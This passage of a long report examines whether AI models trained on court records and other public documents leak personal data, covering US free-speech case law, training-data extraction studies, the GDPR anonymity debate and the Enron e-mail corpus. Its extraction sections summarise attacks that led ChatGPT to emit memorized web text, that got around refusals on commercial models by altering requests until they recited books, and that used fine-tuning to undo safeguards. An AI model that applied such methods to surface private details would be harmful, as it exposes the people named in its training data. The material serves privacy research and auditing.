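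California briefly adopted a general version of the idea. Its Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 exempted information from government records, but only if a business used the information for a purpose compatible with the government's reason for keeping and publishing it. Legislators deleted the condition in 2019, before the act took effect. If the condition had survived, California, where many AI companies are based, would have had a rule close to Canada's.

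### Would a ban on training survive?

If Congress prohibited companies from training AI models on public records that contain personal information, a developer would probably cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) to challenge the ban. Pharmacies sold records showing which doctors prescribed which drugs, without patients' names, and data companies turned them into reports that helped drug salespeople tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing unless the doctor consented. The Supreme Court struck the law down, reasoning that facts are the starting point for much speech and that restricting how people use information they already hold can restrict what they can say. The majority based the point about restricting use partly on *Seattle Times*, even though that case had upheld such a restriction on discovery material.

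A model's answers consist of words, and a developer would argue that training is the reading that makes those answers possible. Courts have protected the materials needed for speech before. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. A training ban that singled out public records would look especially suspicious, because people need these documents most to discuss their government, and the same company could still train on gossip sites. The ban would also prevent a developer from using court judgments to explain the law to people who cannot afford lawyers.

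The government would reply that training is commercial data processing and that adjusting weights communicates nothing. It would add that the Court struck down Vermont's law in *Sorrell* because the law was discriminatory. Vermont let researchers and others use the same records but targeted drug companies because it disliked the effect of their sales talks. The majority suggested that a stricter law, which allowed disclosure only in a few well-justified circumstances, would raise a different question. Justice Breyer, dissenting, regarded even Vermont's law as ordinary economic regulation.

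Lower courts have upheld some privacy laws against similar challenges. In 2001 a federal appeals court let the Federal Trade Commission stop the credit agency TransUnion from selling marketing lists drawn from its credit files, because the information was of purely private concern. In 2015 another appeals court upheld the drivers' act against the *Chicago Sun-Times*, which had printed police officers' heights, weights and other physical details from their driver records. The decision closest to AI training involves Clearview AI. In 2021 a state judge in Chicago accepted that turning public photographs into searchable faceprints has some First Amendment protection, but refused to dismiss a suit under an Illinois law that requires consent. She applied a middle level of scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The case settled,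 so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

If courts treat training like faceprinting, whether a ban survives would depend mostly on its scope. A total ban would probably fail even this middle test, because it would also stop training on judges' reasoning and on records from which the developer had removed names, neither of which exposes anyone. A rule requiring developers to remove identifying details about private people from sensitive records before training would have a fair chance of passing. The rule should cover such details from any source, since a law limited to public records would face the objection that defeated Florida's limit on the mass media. It should also exempt information about officials, whose conduct is the reason many of these records are public.

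The government has a stronger legal position if it sets conditions before releasing records, as California did with arrest records. Congress could have required people who downloaded the Epstein database to agree not to train models on it. But some justices in *United Reporting* worried about laws that give information to some speakers and withhold it from others, so a condition that favoured newspapers over AI companies could still face a narrower challenge. Such conditions also bind only the people who accept them. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who broadcast a phone call that someone else had illegally recorded, because he had taken no part in the recording and the subject was of public concern. A developer who copied the files from an independent website might rely on similar reasoning, at least for the parts of the files that concern the public.

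## What extraction experiments show about memorized text

Several rules in earlier sections depend on what a trained model reveals about the people in its training text. Siren, for example, would have to show that a model trained on its criminal judgments cannot reveal a named person's conviction. Researchers test this with extraction experiments, mostly on books and web pages. Only one experiment below used court records, so applying the results to tribunal judgments requires some care.

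### The first extractions

Around 2020, many researchers believed that large language models memorized almost none of their training text. They expected memorization only in models that overfit, meaning they predict their training text much better than new text. Large models barely overfit, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text and usually go over each document only a few times.

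In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) found that a model can memorize particular passages even when it shows little memorization on average. They studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web pages. They generated 600,000 samples from the model and ranked them using several measures of how unusually well it predicted them. One measure compared GPT-2's predictions with how far an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the same text. Such a program can shrink repetitive text but not a string of random digits, so random digits that GPT-2 predicts easily probably come from its training data. The researchers picked 1,800 high-ranking samples, searched for them online and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. They identified 604 distinct memorized passages.

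Of these, 46 named people outside news stories, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the text came from a single document. GPT-2 had memorized the usernames of six people from one online chat and an 87-character random string that appeared ten times on one page. It also reproduced pages that had since disappeared from the web. It sometimes confused people. One sample described the real murder of a woman in 2013 but gave the killer the name of a victim of the 2016 nightclub shooting in Orlando.

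The researchers looked for any memorized text, not for text about a particular person, and examined only the samples that seemed most likely to be memorized. Their success rate of one in three is therefore the share of those samples that were memorized, not the share of its training data that GPT-2 memorized.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that ChatGPT could still reproduce memorized text after the further training that teaches chatbots to answer as assistants. That training had seemed to prevent this, and at first they found that only about 0.02 per cent of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to long sequences copied from the web. Then they found a kind of prompt that made it stop answering as an assistant and produce raw web text. For $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorized passages,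 the longest over 4,000 characters, and confirmed the matches against nine terabytes of web text.

The researchers also checked 15,000 of the attack's outputs for personal details, and 16.9 per cent contained memorized ones, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses. An ordinary user, not running the attack, would have seen far fewer. The researchers told OpenAI about the flaw 90 days before publishing. The attack did not work on the other commercial models they tried.

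### How likely a passage is to appear

A chatbot usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model has calculated, so the same prompt can produce different text each time. The generation probability of a passage is the chance that the model writes exactly that passage after a given opening. It is the product of the probabilities q₁ to qₖ that the model gives to the passage's k tokens in turn:

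p = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ

If a model gives each correct token a probability of 87 per cent, it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of generating a 50-token passage exactly.

One chance in a thousand sounds safe, but people can ask more than once. The passage fails to appear in one attempt with probability 1 − p, and in n independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears at least once is therefore

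1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance that a single attempt produces the memorized text, is 0.001, the chance of producing it at least once is about 10 per cent in a hundred attempts, 63 per cent in a thousand and 95 per cent in three thousand. The chance is the same whether one person makes a thousand attempts or a thousand people make one each. But this applies only to attempts that use a suitable opening, and few people will type the opening of a particular tribunal judgment.

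The usual laboratory test gives the model only one attempt. The model receives 50 tokens of a training document and picks the most probable token at every step, and the test checks whether the next 50 tokens match. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example that fails this test because the model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens but the correct next token was its second choice. If the model instead picks tokens at random, weighted by probability, it writes the whole passage 16.2 per cent of the time, so at least one of six attempts would succeed about two times in three. In tests on the Enron e-mails, repeated attempts could recover up to seven times as many passages as the usual test.

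### Whole books

By 2025 researchers could extract much longer texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) looked for memorized text from 200 books in 14 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few books entirely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it wrote out nearly the whole book.

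Companies that sell access to a chatbot add safeguards against the extraction of memorized text, such as training the chatbot to refuse and filtering its answers. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model a sentence or so from the start of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more if the first answer was close to the original. They counted only long passages that matched the book almost word for word.

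Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 reproduced 76.8 and 70.3 per cent of the same *Harry Potter* book without the researchers having to get around their safeguards. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, the researchers had to do so by trying many altered versions of the request. Claude then produced 95.8 per cent of the book. GPT-4.1 needed about twenty times as many tries and refused to continue after the first chapter, so it produced only 4 per cent.

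These are the most striking results, but most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers used different settings for each model and did not try to extract as much text as possible from any of them, so the figures cannot be used to rank the four companies. All four now sell newer models, which the study does not cover.

### Recall after fine-tuning

Safeguards that teach a model not to recite a text leave the text in its weights. Further training can undo the safeguards, even if it uses different text. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its original training data.

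*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports much larger effects. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on books by one author, then tested them on a book they had held back. They gave the model a detailed summary of each excerpt, collected 100 versions of the passage, and counted every run of at least five consecutive words that matched the book. For Gillian Flynn's *Gone Girl*, the share of the book covered by these matches rose from 6.2 per cent before fine-tuning to about 35 per cent afterwards. For some books it reached 85 to 90 per cent.

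Cooper's paper criticizes this study for counting five-word matches, which are far too short because a fluent writer will often write a phrase like "two cups on the table" by chance. The field's usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The summaries also contained many of the book's words in the right order, so a capable model could reassemble some phrases without having memorized them. The researchers removed only exact five-word overlaps with the summary.

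The paper did not run the same test on books published after the models' training, which would have shown how much of the coverage was luck. As a partial check, it reported results for models fine-tuned on invented stories. Even after this fine-tuning, GPT-4o covered 19.4 per cent of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, up from 6.3 per cent before. The paper called this result "near-zero extraction".

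Cooper co-wrote both book studies above and has a stake in the stricter standard, but the missing comparison is a real gap. Cooper accepts that the longest passages, including one of around 460 words, are genuine extraction. The effect is therefore real, although the coverage figures are unreliable. The effect matters for court records because many companies let customers fine-tune their models. A developer who tests only the finished chatbot may miss text that a customer could later extract through fine-tuning.

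### Memorized text and good guesses

The dispute is about how to tell memorization from prediction. A model can produce a passage from its training text because it memorized the passage or because the wording is predictable. The two are especially hard to distinguish in tribunal judgments. For example, a model can continue "The claimant was employed by the respondent as a" with "care assistant from" without having memorized the case.

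Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, propose running the same extraction procedure on training passages and on similar passages that the model cannot have seen. To show why this is needed, they use the example of a published method that searches for a short prompt to draw out a known sentence. It worked on the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing the shots you don't take, which is widely quoted online. It also worked on something a basketball player said in 2026, long after the model's training ended.

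Their method is a conformal test, a way of deciding whether a new item stands out from a set of comparable ones. The researchers score the passage under suspicion, for example by its generation probability. They then score N control passages from outside the training data and calculate a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

Suppose someone suspects that a model memorized a sentence from a 2019 employment judgment. She scores it and 999 similar sentences from judgments published after the model's training ended. If four of the new sentences score at least as high, the p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005.

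The formula works because a 2019 sentence that had not been in the training data would be just another sentence of the same kind, equally likely to land at any rank among the thousand, so it would land in the top five only 0.5 per cent of the time. She decides in advance what rate of false alarms to accept, say 1 per cent, and claims memorization only if the p-value is no higher than that.

With 99 controls, the p-value cannot fall below 1 per cent, so a stricter test needs more controls. The limit on false alarms also applies to each sentence separately. Testing 10,000 sentences the model never saw may produce up to 100 or so false alarms at the 1 per cent level.

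The controls must contain only new text, which is hard to ensure. When the researchers used a recent *Hunger Games* novel as a control, it quoted Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which every large model has been trained on. New judgments often quote statutes and old rulings, so someone would have to remove those quotations first. Any left in would make the test more likely to miss memorization, not more likely to report it falsely.

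The researchers applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose developers published its training data. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in that data and 5,000 from entries written after training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued the passage correctly. When they asked for the next 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive rate, which they calculated from the new entries, was 1.84 per cent. The model thus reproduced the new passages about a quarter as often as the training passages, and a researcher who tested only the training passages would have attributed the whole 7.54 per cent to memorization.

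At a match length of 50 tokens, the model reproduced only 0.74 per cent of the training passages, but the false-positive rate fell to 0.04 per cent. The one false positive was a control passage that turned out to have been in the training data. A long match is therefore rarer, but much better evidence that the model was trained on a passage.

### Why failed attempts prove little

If a researcher tries to extract a court judgment from a model and fails, the result shows only that one method failed on one model. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages that ChatGPT had already revealed under their attack, gave it all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked it to finish them. It succeeded in 3.5 per cent of cases. A related model with less chatbot training completed 75 per cent of the same passages. Testing only ChatGPT in the ordinary way would have suggested that it had memorized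 very little.

The wording of a prompt can also affect how much memorized text a model reproduces. In the GPT-2 study, the model continued "3.14159" correctly for 25 digits and "pi is 3.14159" correctly for 799. Attacks that sample text without knowing the training data also miss much of what a model has memorized. Nasr and colleagues generated several hundred billion tokens from one open model and found only about 35 per cent of the passages that it could complete when given their true openings.

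Other passages leave a clear trace in the weights but are too improbable to appear in practice. Cooper and colleagues compared four books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. The later books showed how likely the model was to produce a passage by chance, so the researchers could count passages as memorized even when their generation probability was tiny. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but 100,000 attempts would extract only 12.3 per cent of the book word for word. At a thousand attempts per second, it would take almost seven times the age of the universe to have a 95 per cent chance of generating a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹.

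Under this proposal, "extractable memorization" would therefore cover only passages that pass the matched comparison and that someone could obtain in a realistic number of attempts. Failing the comparison does not show whether the model memorized a passage, because the model may have encoded it in a form that this prompt does not reach.

### From books to judgments

The closest experiment to the case of a court record is *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained language models with one or eight billion weights from scratch on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They planted chosen texts in the training data, so they knew exactly which texts each model was trained on and how often each appeared. Some of the planted texts were the opening sentences of European Court of Human Rights cases, which describe the person bringing the case. The researchers randomly assigned texts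 to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

Repetition made extraction much easier. In the bigger model trained on the smaller collection, Wei and colleagues could recover personal details with close to 100 per cent accuracy after 16 copies if they supplied the preceding text. This was the only kind of test they could run on the court cases. On invented biographies they also tried prompting with only a name, and accuracy dropped considerably. So although an employer who types in an applicant's name is the greater danger, they would find it harder to extract details than someone who already has most of a judgment and wants the rest.

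Models can also memorize facts from paraphrases. Wei and colleagues trained another model on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact duplicates. At high levels of repetition, the larger version was better than the model trained on duplicates at answering questions that gave only a name. This is a problem for people whose cases attract attention, because newspapers, law firms and legal blogs all retell them differently. Software that deletes duplicate pages before training will not catch these versions.

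Model size and the amount of other training text have opposite effects on memorization. The eight-billion-parameter model memorized texts after fewer copies than the one-billion-parameter model, but the same number of copies had less effect among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Commercial models are much larger than these and train on far more text. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, for example. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a safe number of copies for commercial models.

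Memorization also depends on when in training a model sees a text. When the researchers planted texts only in the first quarter of training, the finished model no longer remembered them. When they planted them in the last quarter, it memorized more than usual. This suggests that fine-tuning a general model on a few thousand judgments at the end of its training carries a much greater risk of memorization than including the same judgments in a web crawl of trillions of tokens.

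A model is less likely to reproduce the whole of a longer passage, because every extra token multiplies the probability by a number below one. But it is more likely to continue a passage correctly when given a longer opening, and someone with the first page of a judgment can supply one. Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) found in *The Model's Language Matters* that the medical sentences their models repeated tended to be slightly longer than average.

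Researchers fine-tuned small models on the same kind of medical text in four languages. When they prompted the models with five-word openings, they extracted fewer than 1,000 distinct passages in English and more than 8,000 in Italian. They started from a different model for each language, so language may not be the cause of the difference. Still, a test in English is weak evidence that a model trained on Swedish judgments is safe.

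The effect of rarity is harder to assess. A text that appears once in the training data is less likely to be memorized than one that appears a hundred times. But a model that produces the right unusual detail almost certainly learned it, because it could not have guessed it from general knowledge. An unusual name is probably a better cue than a common one, because a model trained on text about hundreds of people called Sarah Jones has no basis for connecting the name with any one of them.

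Very few judgments are copied and quoted online as widely as *Harry Potter*. Most decisions in the British employment register probably appear on the government's website and a few others. A British tribunal also tends to name the claimant at the top of a judgment and call her "the claimant" after that, so her name and her medical history may be many pages apart. A large general model that saw the ambulance worker's judgment once is therefore unlikely to recite it or to connect her name with an overdose.

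A few cases are different. The Epstein survivors' names appear in many documents that several websites have copied, and journalists have rewritten the contents thousands of times. Globe24h repeated Canadian litigants' names on a smaller scale by adding one more copy of each decision to the web.

The laboratory standard is also poorly suited to the harm that people named in judgments fear. A model can harm someone by linking their name to a diagnosis in twelve words, but that is too short to count as extraction under the 50-token rule. The rule is meant to avoid wrongly concluding that a model has memorized a text, which makes sense in a copyright case about a book. For a privacy claim, it would be better to run the matched comparison on the detail itself, testing whether the model gives the claimant's true diagnosis a higher probability than equally plausible ones. Wei and colleagues did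 something similar by having a model choose among ten candidate answers, which worked better than having it write the answer.

### Is the model itself personal data?

If a finished model still contains personal data, the GDPR also covers storing and selling the model, and the people whose data it contains may be able to demand erasure.

In a July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model stores no personal data. Software cuts a name into tokens, often fragments of words, and training turns these into numerical relationships among all the tokens in the dataset. The commissioner reasoned that, as a result, no entry in the weights identifies anyone. Output that matches someone's details is not conclusive evidence of stored data, on this view, because a model can produce it by chance. The commissioner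 also doubted that people are reasonably likely to use attacks that extract training data, given the effort required.

On this view, a claimant could ask a chatbot company to correct or stop an answer about her, but not to change the model. A breach of the GDPR during training also would not make it unlawful for someone else to use the finished model.

The European Data Protection Board concluded in Opinion 28/2024 that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so regulators must assess each model individually. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's training data directly from it, and very unlikely that a query would return that data, whether or not the user wanted it. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, and they should also look at how well the developer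 tested the model against known attacks. A model built to provide information about the people in its training data cannot be anonymous.

The experiments fit the Board's approach better. The point about fragments doesn't show that a model holds no memorized text, because Llama also stores *Harry Potter* as numerical relationships among tokens and can still write out the book. In a copyright case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a German court held that text memorized in a model's weights can be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal in early 2026, according to Ahmed and colleagues, and it does not interpret the GDPR. The argument about chance was reasonable in 2024, when researchers mostly compared training passages with unseen ones informally, but regulators can now test it with the matched comparison. Extraction also doesn't always take much effort anymore,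 since two commercial models recited most of a novel when asked.

Hamburg's view still fairly describes most people's position. The weights of a large general model probably hold nothing recoverable about a claimant whose judgment appeared once in the training data. But the Board's test covers every person in those data, so a few dozen people with widely copied cases are enough to prevent the whole model from counting as anonymous. It would be more sensible to apply the test to each person separately, since someone whose data cannot be recovered from the model has nothing in it to correct or erase.

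Much depends on which means of extraction are reasonably likely. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* is stored in Llama's weights but would not come out word for word in 100,000 attempts. If the same were true of a court judgment, a developer who offered only a chatbot could argue that extraction was too unlikely to matter. The argument is weaker for a developer who releases the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune the model to weaken its safeguards or calculate the probability it gives to any sentence. An insurer who suspected that an applicant had once taken an overdose might be able to check without getting the model to write a sentence saying so, by comparing that sentence's probability with those of other sentences.

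Only the developer can easily measure the risk. It has both the weights and the training text, so it can run the model once over each sentence that contains a name and calculate how likely the model is to generate it. An outsider can only send prompts and look at the answers, as the Canadian regulators had to when OpenAI did not let them examine its systems. A regulator applying the Board's test should therefore ask the developer for these calculations, and should not accept a list of failed attacks as proof that a model is anonymous.

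## The Enron e-mails as training data

Outsiders can check a model's output against its training text when the developer publishes that text. Researchers doing this with real people's details have often used the e-mails of Enron, a Houston energy trading company that collapsed in 2001 amid fraud. An American regulator put the messages online in 2003, and they later became a university dataset and then training text for several language models.

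### Why the regulator published them

In 2000 and 2001, electricity prices in California soared, and blackouts affected more than a million people. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) collected Enron's e-mails while investigating whether traders had manipulated the western power markets. FERC's *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) gives two reasons for publishing the record, which ran to more than two terabytes. Publication would help the public "understand better the evidentiary record" behind the commission's decisions, and it would help in later proceedings about the same events. The order overrode any protective orders in FERC's own pending cases.

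Three companies objected that the record contained employees' personal information and private conversations. FERC called the private conversations "unfortunate" but said the public's need for the full record outweighed them, and that redacting them would take too long. It gave companies three days to send in copies without Social Security numbers and similar details. One company did so, but Enron did not respond. On 26 March 2003, FERC published Enron's e-mails with the rest of the record.

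Pat Wood, then the chair of FERC, said in an interview broadcast by the podcast 99% Invisible that about 95 per cent of the e-mails were of no interest to his investigators. He thought a member of the public might find something the investigators had missed. This is a fair argument for releasing records in bulk, but it means that FERC published most of the messages without believing they were evidence of anything.

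### What came down and what stayed up

The release covered more than 1.6 million e-mails and documents from 176 current and former staff, according to Swartz's *The electronic records conundrum*. It included bank records, messages about children and relationships, and a payroll list with every employee's Social Security number. It also exposed people who had never worked at Enron, including one who had confessed to a youthful crush on an employee, according to Techdirt's *Personal Emails To And From Enron Employees Online For Everyone To See* (2003).

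Enron filed the first of seven removal requests two days after the release, and employees phoned FERC's enforcement hotline. On 7 April an appeals court ordered FERC to take the Enron e-mails down temporarily, and FERC did so that day. In a Federal Register notice (2003), FERC gave people until 17 April to identify specific documents and warned that general complaints would not be enough. About 100 employees volunteered to search the messages.

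The requests covered 141,379 documents, about 8 per cent of the Enron e-mails that FERC had taken offline, according to FERC's *Order on Rehearing and on Motion on Disclosure of Information* (2003). FERC put the other 92 per cent, which nobody had flagged, back online. FERC's *Third Order on Re-Release of Data* (2004) reports that its staff reviewed 124,697 documents after setting aside duplicate requests. Over three rounds, they decided to withhold 29,085 permanently, including Social Security numbers, performance evaluations, personal photographs and spam, and to re-release the other 95,612. FERC later admitted that its staff had cleared some personal documents by mistake.

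California's attorney general and several other parties asked FERC to release redacted versions of the withheld documents. FERC refused in its *Order on Rehearing* (2004), partly because its software could not redact. It also wrote that releasing employees' personal information "would serve no public interest". By its own account, FERC's reason for publishing the e-mails did not cover those details.

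### From evidence to research dataset

Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the research institute SRI International were then building an AI assistant in a project that later led to Apple's Siri, but they had only small collections of e-mail. According to MIT Technology Review's *The Immortal Life of the Enron E-mails* (2013), FERC had posted the messages in an unusable format, so Leslie Kaelbling of MIT bought the raw files from a government contractor for $10,000. The researchers repaired errors, left out attachments and deleted some messages at the request of affected employees. The resulting dataset held about half a million messages from about 150 people, mostly senior managers, according to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015).

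Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, proposed using the messages to study how people sort e-mail into folders. They started with 619,446 messages and removed computer-generated folders, many full of duplicates, which left 200,399. Other researchers used the corpus to work on spam filters and software that reminds people of forgotten messages. According to Quartz's *The emails that brought down Enron still shape our daily lives*, Google used it to train a prototype of Gmail's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence.

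Private details survived the cleaning. In 2013 a reporter for MIT Technology Review browsed the mail of Vincent Kaminski, a manager who had repeatedly warned about practices at Enron, and found a home phone number and his wife's name. Lawyers used a separate version to test software for searching discovery documents, and it contained more sensitive details. *Lessons from EDRM/FERC/Enron Data Privacy Breaches* (2013) reports that a company working with it found more than 7,500 items of personal data, including Social Security numbers, credit card numbers and home addresses, some belonging to employees' spouses and children. The distributor, EDRM, and the software company Nuix then removed more than 10,000 items, according to *Nuix and EDRM Republish Enron Data Set* (2013). EDRM no longer offers the older versions, but people who had already downloaded them could keep them.

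### Into the Pile

The research group EleutherAI assembled the Pile, a public collection of 825 gibibytes of text from 22 sources, for training language models. Biderman, Bicheno and Gao (2022) explain in *Datasheet for the Pile* that they valued the Enron messages because their other sources contained hardly any e-mail. *The Pile* (2021) treats the body of each message as one document. EleutherAI's GPT-Neo and GPT-J are among the models trained on the collection.

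The e-mails emerged from FERC's investigation of power prices, and Kaelbling and the other researchers prepared the dataset to develop software. The datasheet wrongly says that the e-mails came from an investigation into Enron's accounting and that the dataset was created to aid that investigation. The mistake did no obvious harm, but a developer cannot compare its own purpose with the original if it is wrong about what the original was.

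### Recall and guesswork in GPT-Neo

Because the Pile is public, researchers know that GPT-Neo was trained on these messages. In *Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?*, Huang, Shao and Chang (2022) tested whether three sizes of the model could produce e-mail addresses. They distinguished between completing an address when given the text that preceded it in the training data and producing it when given the owner's name, which they called association.

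Enron addresses have the form firstname.lastname@enron.com, so anyone who knows a person's name can guess the address. The researchers excluded these addresses and kept 3,238 pairs of names and addresses at other domains. The table shows the percentage of addresses that each model produced correctly when it chose the most probable token at each step.

| What the model received | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
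|---|---|---|---|
| Preceding 50 tokens | 0.90 | 3.03 | 5.47 |
| Preceding 100 tokens | 0.86 | 4.57 | 7.60 |
| Preceding 200 tokens | 1.11 | 5.53 | 8.80 |
| Name only, best prompt | 0.22 | 0.49 | 1.24 |
| Name, domain and five examples | 21.28 | 35.05 | 37.06 |

The last row is less alarming than it looks because it mostly reflects guesswork. The researchers had given the model the company's domain and five other people's addresses there. A simple rule that copied the most common format in those examples scored 46.85 per cent, better than any of the models. Of the largest model's 1,200 correct answers, all but 17 fitted a common pattern such as initial plus surname.

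Given only a person's name, the model produced at most one correct address with each of three prompts. A fourth prompt, which imitated the header of a quoted message, produced 40. Huang and colleagues concluded that the model was mostly continuing familiar text, not connecting the person with the address. They then ran the fourth prompt on the same number of addresses that were in the Enron archive but not in the training text. The model got 0.19 per cent right, or about six, so it had probably memorised most of the 40.

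The results with preceding text are harder to interpret. Of the 285 addresses that the largest model completed correctly after 200 tokens, 243 fitted a common pattern. The preceding text may also have included the owner's name or a colleague's address at the same company, which would make the address easier to guess. The 42 addresses that did not fit a common pattern, 1.3 per cent of the test set, are the best evidence of memorization. The correctly completed addresses had appeared in the corpus a median of 30 times, against 6 for the whole set.

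Huang and colleagues thought the risk to any particular person was low but might grow with larger models. They pointed out that an attacker who already has the text before an address can usually read the address too. That is less reassuring if the publisher has since withdrawn the document and the attacker has only part of a copy.

### Later tests on the same messages

*DecodingTrust* (2023) applied similar prompts to OpenAI's GPT models, using about 3,300 pairs and again leaving out Enron's own addresses. OpenAI has not published those models' training data, so a correct answer is harder to trace to the corpus. *Quantifying Association Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2023) added 3,113 phone numbers from the messages. Phone numbers test memory better than e-mail addresses do, because a model cannot work them out from the owner's name.

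Researchers were still using the corpus in 2026, when *On the Privacy of LLMs* reported the results of prompting GPT-J 5,000 times with an empty e-mail header. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different addresses that appear in the Enron messages. GPT-J readily writes addresses that merely look real, and checking against the training data excludes these. But a model that has learned Enron's address format and some common names could still produce a real employee's address by chance, so some of the 374 may be guesses. The model may also have memorized addresses that did not appear in these replies.

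*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) measures how much a model's correct answers overlap with the prompt. In one model, the correct Gmail addresses overlapped heavily with the cues the researchers supplied. The paper also reran earlier Enron tests on GPT-J.

Other studies examine fine-tuned models. *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* (2023) found personal details from the Enron e-mails in the output of a fine-tuned GPT-3. *Discovering Universal Activation Directions for PII Leakage in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned newer models, including Meta's LLaMA-3-8B, on the e-mails to compare methods of extracting names, phone numbers and addresses.

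Further training can also make a model reproduce details it already holds. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that a model can begin to reproduce an e-mail address after training on other text that shares fragments with the address. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) reports a much larger effect. On 757 pairs of Enron names and addresses, a three-round fine-tuning procedure raised the share of addresses recovered from 27.0 to 77.7 per cent. Fine-tuning on random model-generated text also recovered a substantial share.

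Guesswork may account for part of that rise. Many senders in these mailboxes worked at Enron, so their addresses can be inferred from their names. In a separate comparison, the same procedure recovered 61.3 per cent of regularly structured details but only 2.0 per cent of random ones. Fine-tuning therefore seems to restore a model's ability to reconstruct an address much more than its memory of arbitrary details. *Sleeping Secrets* warns that the Enron result may not hold for other collections of names and addresses.

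### What a correct answer proves

Suppose a chatbot gives a stranger a woman's work e-mail address, and she claims that the model contains her personal data. If the address is her first and last name at a company's domain, the model might have guessed it without training on her messages, in which case retraining without them would not prevent this. Her claim is stronger if the detail can't be guessed from her name, such as a phone number, or if the model is much less accurate about similar people outside its training data, as in the matched comparison described earlier.

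A model that correctly guesses a person's contact details can still harm her, because it tells a stranger how to reach her. A company can filter out the answer whether the model guessed or memorized it. The distinction mainly affects the remedy, because changing the model's weights helps only if they hold her details.

### Did the reuse fit the purpose?

FERC released the e-mails so that people could check its decisions about the power markets, which has little to do with training a language model. Under the GDPR's compatibility test, this weak link and the e-mails' private content would count against the reuse, although researchers might rely on the exception for scientific research. The United States had no such general test and FERC attached no conditions to the files, so the useful question is whether the reuse was justified.

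The corpus benefited research by letting people without access to a large organisation's servers study business e-mail. Owen Rambow, who has used it to teach computers about conversation, told 99% Invisible that researchers had previously worked mostly with newspapers or stilted laboratory dialogues. Most studies of the corpus looked for general patterns and did not need to identify anyone. Huang and colleagues argued that testing for leaks on messages that were already public caused no further loss of privacy, whereas collecting new personal data would have required consent.

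The people in the messages had no say, and most had done nothing wrong. Mitchell Taylor, a former managing director, said nobody defended Enron's staff because the public saw the company as "the evil empire". Each user of the e-mails depended on someone earlier to have dealt with privacy. FERC expected the companies to flag private material. Rambow "relied on the process having worked", although the first message he saw in one release was very personal. EleutherAI added the e-mails to its training data after researchers had used them for years.

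There is a strong case for reusing the e-mails in studies that share the messages only with researchers and publish only general findings. The case is weaker for including them in a general training set, because anyone can use the resulting models and because a model can learn how people write e-mail from messages with the names and addresses replaced. Tests of whether models leak personal data no longer need real people's data either, since Wei and colleagues planted invented biographies in their training data.

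Wood has said that he lost sleep over the release. He would still publish many of the e-mails but would take much more care to remove personal material first. In 2003 FERC thought this would delay the release too long, but Enron's volunteers needed only about ten days to search the messages for sensitive material. A short delay for this work would have done the public little harm and would have protected people before anyone copied the files.

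## The Pile of Law: filters, masking and limits on reuse

Courts usually decide what to leave out before they publish, whereas FERC published Enron's e-mails first and looked for private details afterwards. In *Pile of Law* (2022), Henderson, Krass and colleagues at Stanford asked whether AI developers could use the courts' rules on what to leave out. They collected about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources, including American court opinions and filings, decisions on veterans' benefits, contracts, statutes, and appeal rulings from Ontario and British Columbia. They wanted to provide training text for legal language models and to study how governments balance openness against privacy.

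Developers had few rules of their own. The researchers compared five well-known collections of training text, including the Pile and the one used to train GPT-3, and found that none had a filter for sensitive personal information.

### What courts leave out

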